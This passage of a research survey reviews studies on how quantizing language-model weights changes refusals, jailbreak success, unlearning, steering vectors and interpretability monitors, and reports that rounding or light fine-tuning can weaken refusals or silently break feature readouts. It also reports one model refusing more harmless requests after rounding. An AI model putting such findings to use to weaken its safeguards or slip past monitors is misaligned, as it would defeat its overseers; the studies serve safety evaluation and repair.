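Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how small the updates are. Common unlearning benchmarks use peak learning rates of 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0003 for the original training of Llama 3 8B. Unlearning therefore changes the weights so little that many round to the same values as before. Larger updates survive rounding better but do more damage to the model's other abilities. Confining them to the parts of the network most relevant to the unwanted text helped, but the results depended heavily on the exact settings.

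The same mechanism could affect any safety training that changes the weights only slightly. But refusal training changes how a model uses its knowledge instead of removing it as unlearning does, so these percentages can't be used to estimate how often a rounded chat model will answer harmful requests.

### Conflicting audits of refusals

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured refusals directly in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. Its main measure was the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers. Under sampling settings that already weakened refusals, rounding the weights with AWQ raised Llama's rate from 29.8% to 42.4% at 4 bits and 39.1% at 8 bits. Gemma's rose from 9.4% to 17.9% at 4 bits. Scores for general usefulness fell only slightly.

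The other three methods they tested fine-tune the model as part of quantization. With QLoRA and ten harmless training examples, Llama's rate rose from 0.3% to 42.3% at 4 bits and 41.7% at 8 bits. An 8-bit step is a sixteenth the size of a 4-bit step, so the similar results suggest that fine-tuning, not rounding, was the main cause. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals.

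Other audits found smaller or less consistent effects. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025), Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared 24 settings on four benchmarks, including a new set of 1,067 safety questions. They found that each quantization method's effect depended on the model.

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) tested five methods on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Apart from one combination that broke the model completely, quantization changed the attack success rate on one English benchmark by less than 3 percentage points. Safety declined more in other languages. GPTQ cut Llama-3.1-8B's share of safe answers from 83.3% to 78.7% in English, but from 31.9% to 15.3% in Arabic.

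Al Hakim and colleagues conclude that dynamic methods, which set the scale for activations while the model runs, preserve safety better than static ones. However, both dynamic methods used 8 bits, while two of the three static methods used 4. The static 8-bit method was nearly as stable as the dynamic ones on the two models it didn't break, so the number of bits may explain much of the difference.

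### Rounding compared with random changes

Rounding to 4 bits is one of many ways to change a model's weights by the same amount. Audits might disagree because each model has its own weak point, and any change that large would push that model's refusals in the same direction. Or they might disagree because the particular pattern of rounding errors matters. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) designed an experiment to separate these explanations.

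Kaya measured how often three small chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, complied with harmful requests. In the "forced start" setting, the reply to each of 562 requests already began with eight tokens of a compliant answer. In the "free start" setting, the model wrote the whole reply to each of 400 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around refusals.

The main 4-bit format had opposite effects on two of the models:

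- Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content in 24.2% of forced starts, up from 18.0%, but showed no significant change on the jailbreak prompts.
- Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%, and showed no change under a forced start. It was not better at recognising harm, because it also refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the same style, up from 9.5%.
- Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either setting.

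Rounding the weights to 8 bits changed the label on 3% to 10% of individual forced-start replies, but no overall rate changed significantly after correction for multiple tests. A few changed labels are therefore not evidence of weaker safety.

Kaya then computed the rounding error E for each weight matrix and built high-precision models with other errors of matched size. One had the real error with its sign reversed, three had the real errors shuffled within each group, and three had random noise. Others had half or twice the real error. The table shows the change in the share of harmful requests fulfilled, in percentage points.

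| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Half the rounding error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the rounding error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Rounding error reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Six shuffled or random errors, average | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Six shuffled or random errors, range | −2.5 to +2.7 | −7.3 to +6.5 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | +4.8 | +1.0 |
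| Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format for personal computers | −1.2 | +2.5 |

The effects of the random changes averaged close to zero, while the effect of the real rounding error grew almost in proportion to its size. Reversing the error reversed the estimated effect, although neither reversed version on its own differed significantly from the original model. These results suggest that the outcome depends on the rounding errors in the particular copy, rather than on a fixed tendency of the model that any large change would reveal. This helps explain why audits of the same model can disagree.

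These results don't prove that rounding errors are especially harmful. One shuffled error lowered Llama's compliance by 7.3 points, and one random error raised it by 6.5. Kaya also ran the full set of controls only in the two settings where a shift had already appeared, so the rounded copies were likely to look extreme next to six random ones.

General damage to the model did not predict the effect either. Half of Llama's rounding error cut compliance by 5.8 points but lowered the probability of the original model's harmless replies by only about 0.5% per token. MXFP4, the format used by OpenAI's gpt-oss models, did the most damage by this measure but left Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start behaviour almost unchanged.

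The size of the Qwen2.5-3B effect is uncertain. An AI judge put it at 6.2 points, while human labels gave 19.4 (interval 6.0 to 33.4). Kaya was the only human labeller, and most of the other results rely only on the AI judge. The main tests used one deterministic reply per prompt, whereas deployed models usually sample their replies.

### Quality scores as a safety check

People who quantize a model usually check that it still performs well but assume that its refusals still work. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested this assumption on 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. The formats included 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ, as well as several levels from roughly 2 to 8 bits in GGUF, a file format for running models on personal computers. Quality scores measured coherence and similarity to reference texts,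 while the safety tests covered refusals, truthfulness, bias and jailbreaks.

In nine combinations, refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 percentage points while quality fell by less than 2 points or improved. Seven of these were among the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ. The worst was Llama 3.2 1B under GPTQ, where refusals fell by 68.2 points while BERTScore, a measure of similarity to reference text, rose by 8.5. For Mistral 7B under GPTQ, refusals fell by 12.3 points and BERTScore by only 0.3. No human checked the labels, but a second AI judge relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first on 89.9% of them. All nine cases remained after the relabelling.

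Kadadekar also correlated each quality score with each safety score within each model. In all 36 pairings, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly every pairing would split this way by chance if quality and safety were unrelated. All six models would show the same sign only about 3% of the time. Still, the quality scores did not work as a general test of safety. The nine cases are better evidence because those copies would pass a quality check.

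Q4_K_M did well in both studies. None of Kadadekar's six copies in that format had a large hidden loss of refusals, although one failed the wider safety checks. But the studies disagree about Llama 3.2 3B. Kadadekar found that AWQ and GPTQ each cut its refusals by more than 20 points. Kaya found no significant change with AWQ, and *less* compliance with GPTQ. The studies used different prompts and copies, so a result for one copy of "Llama with AWQ" may not hold for another.

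Kadadekar proposes a low-compute screen that checks whether a model's refusals still open with the same phrases after quantization. It flagged all nine cases and one borderline case, and cleared 23 of the 45 quantized copies. However, Kadadekar set the screen's weights and thresholds on the same data, so its accuracy on other models is unknown.

### Uneven losses across abilities

Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) argue in *Jagged Robustness* that quantization damages some abilities and safeguards much more than others. They tested Qwen3-4B at 16 bits, at 8 bits, with AWQ and with a simpler 4-bit method, using 300 items per benchmark. Multiple-choice tests showed no clear gap between the effects on safety and on general ability. With the simpler 4-bit method, accuracy fell by 4.4 points on general knowledge and 5.4 on ethics, and rose by 0.4 on truthfulness.

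The differences appeared when the model wrote its own answers and an AI judge scored them:

| Share of requests fulfilled | 16-bit | 8-bit | AWQ | Plain 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, harmless instructions | 83.3% | 80.3% | 77.7% | 82.3% |
| Harmless requests from real users | 66.0% | 62.7% | 62.3% | 57.7% |
| Requests to deceive | 42.7% | 47.0% | 45.3% | 53.7% |
| Unsafe requests | 14.7% | 13.3% | 11.0% | 19.0% |

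Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that quantization does more damage when a task is vague or morally ambiguous. Their table is compatible with that, but they ran each test only once and reported no confidence intervals. If the two runs are treated as independent samples of 300, the 4.3-point rise for unsafe requests has a margin of error of about 6 points. The 11-point rise for deception has a margin of about 8, so it is harder to attribute to chance. AWQ also made the model slightly less willing to fulfil unsafe requests, so the results don't support a general claim that 4-bit models are less safe.

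The smaller Qwen3-1.7B changed more dramatically at plain 4 bits, with its recorded fulfilment of unsafe requests rising from 56.7% to 77.6%. This result means less because the model was badly damaged overall. The share of highly repetitive replies rose from 3% to 42%, and its score on a coding test fell from 41.5% to 9.2%. An ordinary quality check would detect this damage but would miss Kadadekar's nine cases, where the models still wrote well.

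### Repairs that add safety to the objective

One of several proposed ways to preserve safety under quantization is to repair the model afterwards. Chen and colleagues use the original model to help build a set of safety examples, then train the quantized model on them with DPO. They update only the weights that matter most for safety and leave the rest at their rounded values. They report that this restores safety to the original model's level with little loss of usefulness. Wee and colleagues object that the method requires extra data and keeps some weights at higher precision, which gives up part of the saving from quantization.

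Their own method changes the objective during quantization. It keeps the weights fixed and learns how to rescale and rotate them and the activations before rounding. These transformations would cancel out exactly at full precision, but they change where the rounding errors fall. The method minimises

L = KL( p_FT ‖ p_Q ) − α · KL( p_PT ‖ p_Q )

where p_Q is the quantized model's distribution over next tokens, p_FT that of the safety-trained model and p_PT that of the model before safety training. The first term pulls the quantized model towards the safety-trained one, using the tokens that model considers most likely. The second pushes it away from the earlier model, using the 500 tokens on which the two differ most. This gives the objective the sense of direction that reconstruction error lacks.

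Wee and colleagues tested it with both weights and activations at 4 bits. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.6 before quantization, 57.5 with the best existing method and 60.1 with theirs. The gains were only 0.8 points on Llama 2 7B and 0.3 on Qwen2 7B, while changing the number of tokens in the second term could move Llama 3.1's score by a point or more. They also chose the final settings using the same Llama 3.1 benchmark, which may inflate the main result. A multiple-choice test measures whether a model recognises unsafe behaviour, not whether it would refuse to take part in it.

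Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, use quantization to repair damage from earlier fine-tuning. They train a linear probe at each layer of the original, safe model to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. When they quantize the fine-tuned model, they preserve its activations on harmless requests and push its activations on harmful requests to the harmful side of the probe's boundary. The safety term for a harmful request is

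log( 1 + exp( −(w · h + b) ) )

where h is the quantized activation and w and b are the probe's parameters. The penalty shrinks as the activation moves further onto the side that the probe labels harmful.

After fine-tuning on data that was 10% harmful, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 44.2% of test requests. Quantizing it to 8 bits with the safety term cut this to 8.7% and lowered accuracy on general knowledge only from 48.3% to 47.8%. A separate classifier scored the answers, so the improvement isn't just a better score on the probe. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, the harmful share was 13.6%. With both at 4 bits, it was 2.9%, but Tan and colleagues call that figure meaningless because accuracy dropped to 28.4% and the text became less coherent. Their method works best at 8 bits, where rounding degrades the model least.

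Critical weight protection leaves the most important weights unrounded. Al Hakim and colleagues score each weight by its average squared gradient on safety examples minus its average squared gradient on general text, and add a similar score for fairness. By default, they keep the top 60% of weights at 16 bits and round the rest to 4. This averages 11.2 bits per weight and cuts memory by 30%, compared with 75% for a fully 4-bit model. With only 20% of weights protected, an average of 6.4 bits, Llama 3.1 8B still answered fewer harmful requests than the original model on two English benchmarks, but its SafetyBench accuracy fell by 2.7 points.

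The largest gains that Al Hakim and colleagues reported are hard to explain. The share of safe answers from Llama 3.1 8B in Arabic was 31.9% at full precision, 24.7% with ordinary AWQ and 89.1% with 60% of the weights protected. Keeping weights at their original values could bring the model back to 31.9%, but can't by itself explain a result 57 points higher. They found no loss of general usefulness, but didn't report whether the model also refused harmless requests in Arabic more often.

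All four remedies rely on gradients and on a high-precision model:

| Remedy | What the gradients do | High-precision models required |
|---|---|---|
| Q-resafe | update selected weights | the original safe model |
| Contrastive alignment loss | adjust scaling and rotation before rounding | the safety-trained model and its earlier version |
| Q-realign | adjust scaling and clipping during rounding | the original safe model and the fine-tuned one |
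| Critical weight protection | rank the weights | the original safe model |

A developer who still has the 16-bit model can meet these requirements, at least for models of up to 13 billion parameters, the largest on which researchers have tested the methods. Someone who has only the 4-bit weights can't use the remedies as described. They also can't compare the quantized copy directly with the original, a test Kaya recommends for every such copy.

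## Steering and probing models with rounded weights

Researchers can still steer and probe a model after its weights are rounded. A layer that computed Wx now computes (W + E)x, where E is the rounding error, and the result is still a vector of nearly continuous numbers that they can read or change. But the error may shift the direction that represents a concept, or change how strongly a given steering vector affects the model and what side effects it has.

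### How far the directions move

In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) compared steering in four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters at three precisions: 16-bit weights, 8-bit weights (INT8) and NF4, a 4-bit format designed for weights that follow a bell curve. They built difference-of-means vectors from contrasting texts and added them to the residual stream at one middle layer. One vector changed the sentiment of the text, and another changed the length of the model's reasoning. They computed the vectors separately for each model at each precision, using the same texts.

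The vectors from the rounded models pointed in almost the same direction as those from the 16-bit models. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.989 to 0.998 at INT8 and 0.945 to 0.990 at NF4. At NF4, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest values and Gemma 2 9B the highest. At a cosine of 0.945, a vector of length 1 has a component of 0.945 along the original direction and a component of √(1 − 0.945²) ≈ 0.33 perpendicular to it.

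An earlier study found the same stability for refusal, which, unlike sentiment and length, is a safety behaviour. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, searched the layers and token positions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct for the difference-of-means direction that best controlled refusal. After quantization, the best direction came from the same layer and position as before, and its cosine similarity to the original was 0.990 to 0.996. Removing it made the quantized models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The compression rate was 50%, or 8 bits per weight, so this is not evidence about 4-bit models.

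Chhabra and Khalili contrast quantization with pruning, which sets some weights to zero. The pruned models' refusal directions had a cosine of only 0.337 to 0.902 with the original direction, which they argue explains why pruning harms safety more than quantization does. Part of the gap may arise because the best direction in four of the five pruned models came from a different layer or token position than in the original, and vectors from different places can differ even within one model. The fifth, whose direction came from the same place as in the original, had the highest cosine, 0.902. The study reports attack success rates for the original and pruned models but not for the quantized ones, so it doesn't directly show that a stable direction keeps a model safe.

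Their repair for pruned models reuses the original refusal direction r:

W_new = W + α r rᵀ W

The extra term amplifies the component of the layer's output along r and requires no training. With α at 0.01 or 0.02, it cut one attack's success rate on a pruned Llama 2 from 24% to about 14%, although another attack became slightly more successful on a different pruned copy.

### What steering costs a rounded model

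Steering usually makes a model a little worse at other tasks. Comparing that cost at equal steering strength would be misleading, because a rounded model might simply respond more or less strongly to the same vector. Bhandari and Wade therefore compared costs at equal behavioural effect. They picked a target, normally half of the largest effect seen in the 16-bit model, and found the strength α* at which each version reached it. The cost is

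cost = accuracy(0) − accuracy(α*)

where accuracy is the share of 200 GSM8K maths problems that the model solves. They had first planned to use MMLU, a multiple-choice test, but its scores did not change at any steering strength. A multiple-choice answer takes one forward pass, and they were adding the vector only at the last token position, so it had one chance to act. Solving a maths problem in writing takes hundreds of steps, with the vector applied at each.

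The table shows the cost of steering sentiment in each rounded model minus the cost in the 16-bit model, so a positive number means that rounding increased the cost.

| Model | INT8 (90% interval) | NF4 (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.011 (−0.039 to 0.016) | 0.014 (−0.016 to 0.043) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.012 (−0.039 to 0.063) | 0.012 (−0.055 to 0.079) |
| Mistral 7B | −0.024 (−0.070 to 0.022) | −0.080 (−0.135 to −0.024) |
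| Pooled | −0.010 (−0.026 to 0.007) | −0.017 (−0.067 to 0.033) |

Bhandari and Wade decided in advance to treat differences within 0.03 as equivalent. The pooled INT8 interval fits inside that margin, but the NF4 interval does not, so the NF4 result is inconclusive. They planned to test twelve combinations of model and behaviour, including sycophancy and truthfulness, but these figures cover only three. The steering strength needed for the same effect was 0.74 to 1.12 times the 16-bit strength, with no consistent increase or decrease.

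Mistral's steering result at NF4 is probably less encouraging than it looks. Without steering, Mistral solved 54.5% of the problems at 16 bits, 48.0% at INT8 and 36.5% at NF4. The other three models lost between 2 and 5 percentage points at NF4. Bhandari and Wade suggest that steering reduced Mistral's accuracy less at NF4 partly because the model had less accuracy left to lose. That can shrink the loss but can't turn it into a gain. Steering lowered the 16-bit models' accuracy by at most 0.05 on average, so a difference of −0.080 in the loss means that the steered NF4 model did slightly better at maths than the unsteered one. Noise or some other effect must be contributing. For someone deploying Mistral, the 18 percentage points lost to rounding matter far more than the effect of steering.

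### Abrupt failure when shortening reasoning

Steering the length of reasoning worked only for making it longer. Qwen's median answer grew smoothly from 203 to 258 tokens as the strength rose to 40. Past a certain strength, answers from all four models ran on towards the 2,048-token limit and then stopped ending properly. Steering towards shorter reasoning cut answer length by at most 12% to 30%, and slightly stronger steering made the models stop immediately and return nothing.

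The same failure occurs at 16 bits, so rounding does not cause it. The curves had similar shapes at all three precisions, and steering broke down at similar strengths.

The safe range depended much more on the model. Failures stayed rare up to a strength of 200 in Gemma, but only up to 4 in Mistral. Much of that difference arises because Gemma's activation vectors are about 40 times as long as Mistral's. As a share of the activation vector's length, the safe limit for shortening was about 15% in Qwen, 38% in Mistral, 50% in Gemma and 64% in Llama.

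The cliff also distorted the comparison of costs. An empty answer counts as zero tokens, so the rule for choosing a target treated total collapse as the largest effect and set the target relative to it. Bhandari and Wade fixed the rule by excluding strengths at which more than 10% of answers failed, but they still do not claim a firm result for length. Llama's average cost was 0.021 at 16 bits and 0.231 at INT8, but the INT8 figure varied too much between runs (standard deviation 0.327) to establish a difference.

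### Using a 16-bit vector on a 4-bit model

Two limits matter most when applying these results elsewhere. First, each model used a vector extracted from itself, whereas a safety team might prefer to prepare one vector on the original model and use it on every rounded copy. Second, the activations stayed at 16 bits, so the vector was added to a nearly continuous stream. This second point needs a small qualification for INT8. Makarov (2026) notes in *One Vector or Many?* that the common LLM.int8() method also uses 8-bit values for most activations while multiplying them by the weights. The residual stream between those multiplications keeps its higher precision.

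Makarov tested the transfer of vectors directly, using steering to make Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B less toxic. Besides the ordinary difference of means, the study covers clustered steering, which pushes different tokens in different directions. It groups the activations from toxic comments into clusters, does the same for harmless comments, and pairs nearby clusters. Each toxic cluster i then has its own displacement D_i, and a token with activation x receives the push

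d(x) = Σ_i w_i(x) D_i

where the weights w_i(x) favour the clusters nearest to x. If p_i is the share of the toxic activations in cluster i, then Σ_i p_i D_i is exactly the ordinary difference of means, however the clusters are paired. Suppose two clusters hold 75% and 25% of the activations, with displacements of 2 and 6 along some direction. Ordinary steering pushes every token by 3, while a clustered method can push a token close to the second cluster by nearly 6.

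Recomputing the difference of means on the NF4 model moved it by 11% to 13% of its length, compared with 2% to 3% at INT8. A 13% shift leaves a cosine of at least 0.99 with the original, so these vectors moved less than most of Bhandari and Wade's. The average push of a clustered method moved by about as much when its weights stayed close to the cluster sizes, as the identity predicts. Fitting the vector on new comments would also move it, so part of the shift is not specific to rounding. Makarov estimates that the NF4 shift is at most about 1.5 times the shift from new comments.

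These shifts had little effect on behaviour. At the highest strength, ordinary steering removed 85% of Gemma's toxicity at full precision and 76% of Granite's. The best clustered version removed 88% to 92% of the toxicity on the INT8 and NF4 models, whether Makarov fitted it on the rounded model or transferred it from the original. In 24 comparisons of four kinds of steering at NF4, transfer never left significantly more toxicity than refitting. For ordinary steering and the main clustered versions, any toxicity added by transfer is at most 14% of what ordinary steering leaves, based on the 95% intervals. On Gemma at the highest strength, that limit is about 0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1.

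This is encouraging for anyone who wants to prepare a vector once, but it covers one behaviour in two small models, with replies of at most 50 tokens. Makarov also chose the clustered settings partly by looking at the prompts later used to test them, and did not test anything below 4 bits.

### Reading concepts at different bit widths

Rounding errors that vary from text to text partly cancel out in a steering vector, which averages over many texts, but not in a monitor that reads a concept on each token. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, measured how rounding changes the readings of features found by sparse autoencoders. Duan ran frozen autoencoders, trained on the original models, on the same text before and after rounding the models' weights. A feature "survives" if its readings before and after rounding correlate above 0.9. Perplexity measures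 how badly a model predicts text, so higher perplexity means lower quality.

| Weights | Features surviving, Pythia-70M | Features surviving, Gemma-2-2B | Change in Gemma's perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 98.3% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7-bit | 86.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6-bit | 62.4% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5-bit | 38.0% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4-bit | 14.5% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

At 7 bits, Gemma predicted text better than it did before rounding, even though almost a fifth of its features no longer matched closely. An ordinary quality check would therefore miss the change. The 4-bit figures exaggerate the danger for typical deployed models, because Duan used plain rounding with one step size for each output channel of a weight matrix. Better 4-bit formats use a separate step size for each small group of weights and do much less damage. At 6 bits, 92% of the top quarter of Gemma's features by peak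 activation survived, compared with 5% of the bottom quarter.

Duan didn't test steering, and a feature that fails the 0.9 threshold can still be useful for detection. None of these studies applied an ordinary linear probe from a 16-bit model to a rounded copy without adjusting the probe or the copy. The repair by Tan and colleagues uses the original model's probes, but it changes the quantized activations to suit them.

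Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, read danger recognition in a way that can adapt to each precision. Their readout does need gradients. For each layer ℓ, they estimate a matrix

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

by differentiating the model's final activations with respect to that layer's activations, over 100 calibration texts. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and passing the result through the model's output step gives a list of words that the model is disposed to use later. Rounded weights don't prevent this, because the derivative is with respect to the activations and the weights are constants. Prosvirnin and colleagues estimate the matrices afresh at each precision. After that, each prompt takes one forward pass and no gradients.

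Just before the model starts its reply, they count how many of the top 100 words at each layer concern risk, illegality or refusal. The score is the AUROC of this count for separating dangerous prompts from harmless ones with alarming vocabulary. They compare this score with the share of dangerous prompts that led to an answer graded as harmful.

| Model | Recognition, 16-bit | Recognition, INT8 | Recognition, NF4 | Harmful answers, 16-bit | Harmful answers, NF4 |
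|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 0.976 | 0.975 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.979 | 0.980 | 0.973 | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.969 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, extra safety training | 0.976 | 0.977 | 0.979 | 34.5% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.895 | 0.896 | 0.854 | 20.4% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, refusals removed | 0.593 | 0.604 | 0.679 | 90.4% | 87.5% |

INT8 barely changed recognition, while NF4 weakened it in the smallest model and strengthened it in the model whose refusals had been deliberately removed. Prosvirnin and colleagues suggest that rounding partly undid that removal. If so, it had little practical effect, because the model still refused none of the dangerous prompts. The model with extra safety training has a high harmful share partly because the grader penalises its habit of giving a warning and then offering an alternative.

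A similar score for words about complying rose at NF4 in all six models, by up to 0.048, but the share of harmful answers stayed the same or fell in every model. Prosvirnin and colleagues conclude that greater compliance with dangerous requests is the main vulnerability of quantized models, which their behavioural results don't support. The readout can detect a change inside a model, but on this evidence it doesn't predict whether the model will behave worse.

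### Rounding the activations as well

Steering faces a more basic problem when the activations themselves have only a few possible values. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, round an activation vector h much as others round weights, with the largest value setting the step size. Without clipping, the step at b bits is

s = max|h| / (2^(b−1) − 1)

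Rounding to 4 bits gives seven steps of size s on each side of zero. Any value less than half a step from zero becomes zero, and Sathyanarayanan and Xu call this range the deadzone.

Suppose the largest activation is 14, which makes the step 2. A steering vector leaves that activation alone and adds 0.5 to four others:

| Original activation | With steering | Original, rounded | With steering, rounded |
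|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.2 | 3.7 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 1.3 | 0 | 2 |

Rounding removes the push from three activations and makes it four times too large in the last. If the last activation had been 0.2 instead of 0.8, rounding would have removed the whole vector. At 8 bits the step would be 14/127 ≈ 0.11, so the same push would cover four or five steps and remain almost unchanged.

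In real models, a few very large activations set the step size and most of the others lie close to zero, so the losses and overshoots don't cancel on average as they would if activations were spread evenly between the steps. When Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded the inputs of one type of layer to 4 bits, 93% to 98% of the values became zero. Stronger steering would help more of the vector survive rounding, but only until the model's text becomes incoherent.

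A better remedy is to rotate the activations before rounding, which spreads the large values over many coordinates, and to undo the rotation afterwards. In the same type of layer in Qwen3-1.7B, rotation reduced the largest activation from about 28 times the typical size (the root mean square) to 3.7 times. This shrank the 4-bit rounding step from about 4 times the typical size to about half of it. A much smaller steering vector should then be enough to change the rounded activations, although the study did not test this.

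The closest evidence concerns the model's own signals, not steering vectors. When Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded the residual stream at a single layer to 4 bits, the models kept 68% of their accuracy at continuing a repeated pattern. At 3 bits, they kept 0.1% without rotation and 98% with it. Random noise of the same size as the 3-bit error left 68%, so the damage came mainly from rounding deleting small values together, not from the size of the error. A weak steering vector is the kind of signal that such rounding would delete.

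Patching remained usable with activations at 4 bits. In three rotated models, Sathyanarayanan and Xu used attribution patching to rank the attention heads by their role in a task that required looking up a value in the prompt. They then restored the top 30 heads, out of 448 to 1,152 depending on the model, to their full-precision values and measured the effect exactly on new examples. This recovered 59% to 74% of the log-probability lost to rounding. Steering those heads did not repair the damage. In an unrotated version of Qwen3-1.7B with 6-bit activations, restoring 30 heads recovered 178% of the loss, so the patched model did better than the original. In that case, the percentage doesn't measure the share of the damage that those heads caused.

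## Preference training when the weights are low-bit from the start

Quantization-aware training rounds the weights at every step instead of once at the end, so the model adapts to the rounded weights it will use in deployment. Preference training then has to pass gradients through the rounding, which has no usable slope.

Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 2B4T, a language model with 2 billion parameters, is a well-documented example. *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes training it from scratch on 4 trillion tokens, with weights of −1, 0 or 1 in its main layers. The 1.58 in its name is the approximate number of bits in a choice among three values (log₂ 3). Without embeddings, the model takes up 0.4 GB, compared with 2.6 GB for the 16-bit Qwen2.5 1.5B. It averaged 54.2 over 16 benchmarks, close to Qwen's 55.2.

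### Training through a rounding step

During training, each ternary weight has a high-precision counterpart called a master weight or latent weight. The forward pass uses the rounded version. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Era of 1-bit LLMs*, give the rounding rule, which apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero is

γ = average of |w| over the weight matrix

q = round(w / γ), limited to −1, 0 or 1

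d = γ · q

Here w is the master weight, q is the ternary value and d is the weight the network uses. The ternary value is 0 when w is within γ/2 of zero.

Backpropagation can compute ∂L/∂d, the slope of the loss L with respect to the weight in use. By the chain rule, the slope with respect to the master weight is ∂L/∂d · ∂d/∂w, but rounding makes ∂d/∂w zero or undefined. The straight-through estimator replaces ∂d/∂w with 1. With learning rate η, the simplest update is

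w ← w − η · ∂L/∂d

Suppose γ is 0.02, which puts the upper threshold at 0.01, and a master weight starts at 0.0086. If η is 0.001 and the slope is −0.9 at both steps, each update adds 0.0009:

| | Master weight | Master weight / γ | Ternary value | Weight in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.0086 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| After update 1 | 0.0095 | 0.475 | 0 | 0 |
| After update 2 | 0.0104 | 0.52 | 1 | 0.02 |

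The first update doesn't change the network's output. The second moves the weight in use by 0.02, about 11 times the master weight's total movement over both steps. Without the master copy, rounding would cancel every update of this size and the weight would stay at 0.

### Why a biased gradient often works

The estimator is biased because it treats the weight in use as if it moved smoothly with the master weight, when it actually stays still or jumps. Suppose the loss is (d − 0.006)², which is lowest at d = 0.006. At d = 0 the slope is negative, so training raises the master weight, but d can only jump to 0.02, where the loss is higher. The slope is then positive, and training pushes the master weight back below the threshold.

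If training continues, the weight alternates between 0 and 0.02. The upward and downward pushes balance when the weight spends 30% of the time at 0.02, which makes its average 0.006. The estimator therefore moves the weight in a useful direction on average, but the finished model has to keep either 0 or 0.02.

Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019) provide some theory for this in *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*, which studies networks with rounded activations. Different inputs cross a threshold at different weight settings, so the loss averaged over all possible data is smooth even though the loss on each example jumps. They proved that a well-chosen straight-through estimator points, on average, in a direction that reduces this smooth loss. A poor choice made training unstable near some minima.

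Jeong, Xin and Yin (2025), in *Beyond Discreteness*, extended the analysis to a two-layer network with binary weights and activations and limited data. For n-dimensional Gaussian inputs, on the order of n² examples are enough for the averaged weights to converge to the best solution. In their experiments, the method failed on other kinds of data unless they normalized the data first. BitNet also normalizes its activations before rounding them, but these proofs cover networks far simpler than a language model.

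*Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise* (Schoenbauer, Moro and colleagues, 2024) proves that, when the learning rate is small, a large class of gradient estimators based on smoother approximations of the rounding function trains the weights in almost the same way as the straight-through estimator. Simple gradient descent requires adjusting the learning rate and starting weights to get this match, while adaptive optimizers such as Adam need no adjustment. The result covers rounded weights but not rounded activations.

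The size of the updates matters more, because small updates may not change the rounded weights. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023), who introduced the original 1-bit version in *BitNet*, found that the simplest and most effective remedy was a larger learning rate. BitNet still trained at learning rates that made a 16-bit transformer diverge.

### Applying DPO to BitNet

Microsoft first fine-tuned BitNet b1.58 2B4T on conversations and instructions and found that it needed a higher learning rate and more passes through the data than comparable 16-bit models. Microsoft then trained the model with DPO for two epochs on two public preference datasets, UltraFeedback and MagPie, with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷. The log-probabilities in the DPO loss come from the rounded weights, so only the gradient is approximate.

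Ma and colleagues report that DPO steered the model towards preferred styles of response without significantly damaging its core abilities. They describe this as a qualitative observation and give no scores from before and after DPO. They did not use reinforcement learning or test the model's refusals or its resistance to jailbreaks. BitNet is therefore evidence that DPO can run on a ternary model, but it provides no evidence that DPO makes such a model safe.

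No later study appears to have measured how often a ternary language model answers harmful requests, or to have steered or probed one. Nothing in BitNet's design rules out steering or probing, since activations are 8-bit when they enter the ternary layers. Gradient-based attribution would need a straight-through estimator for the rounded activations, but not for the weights.

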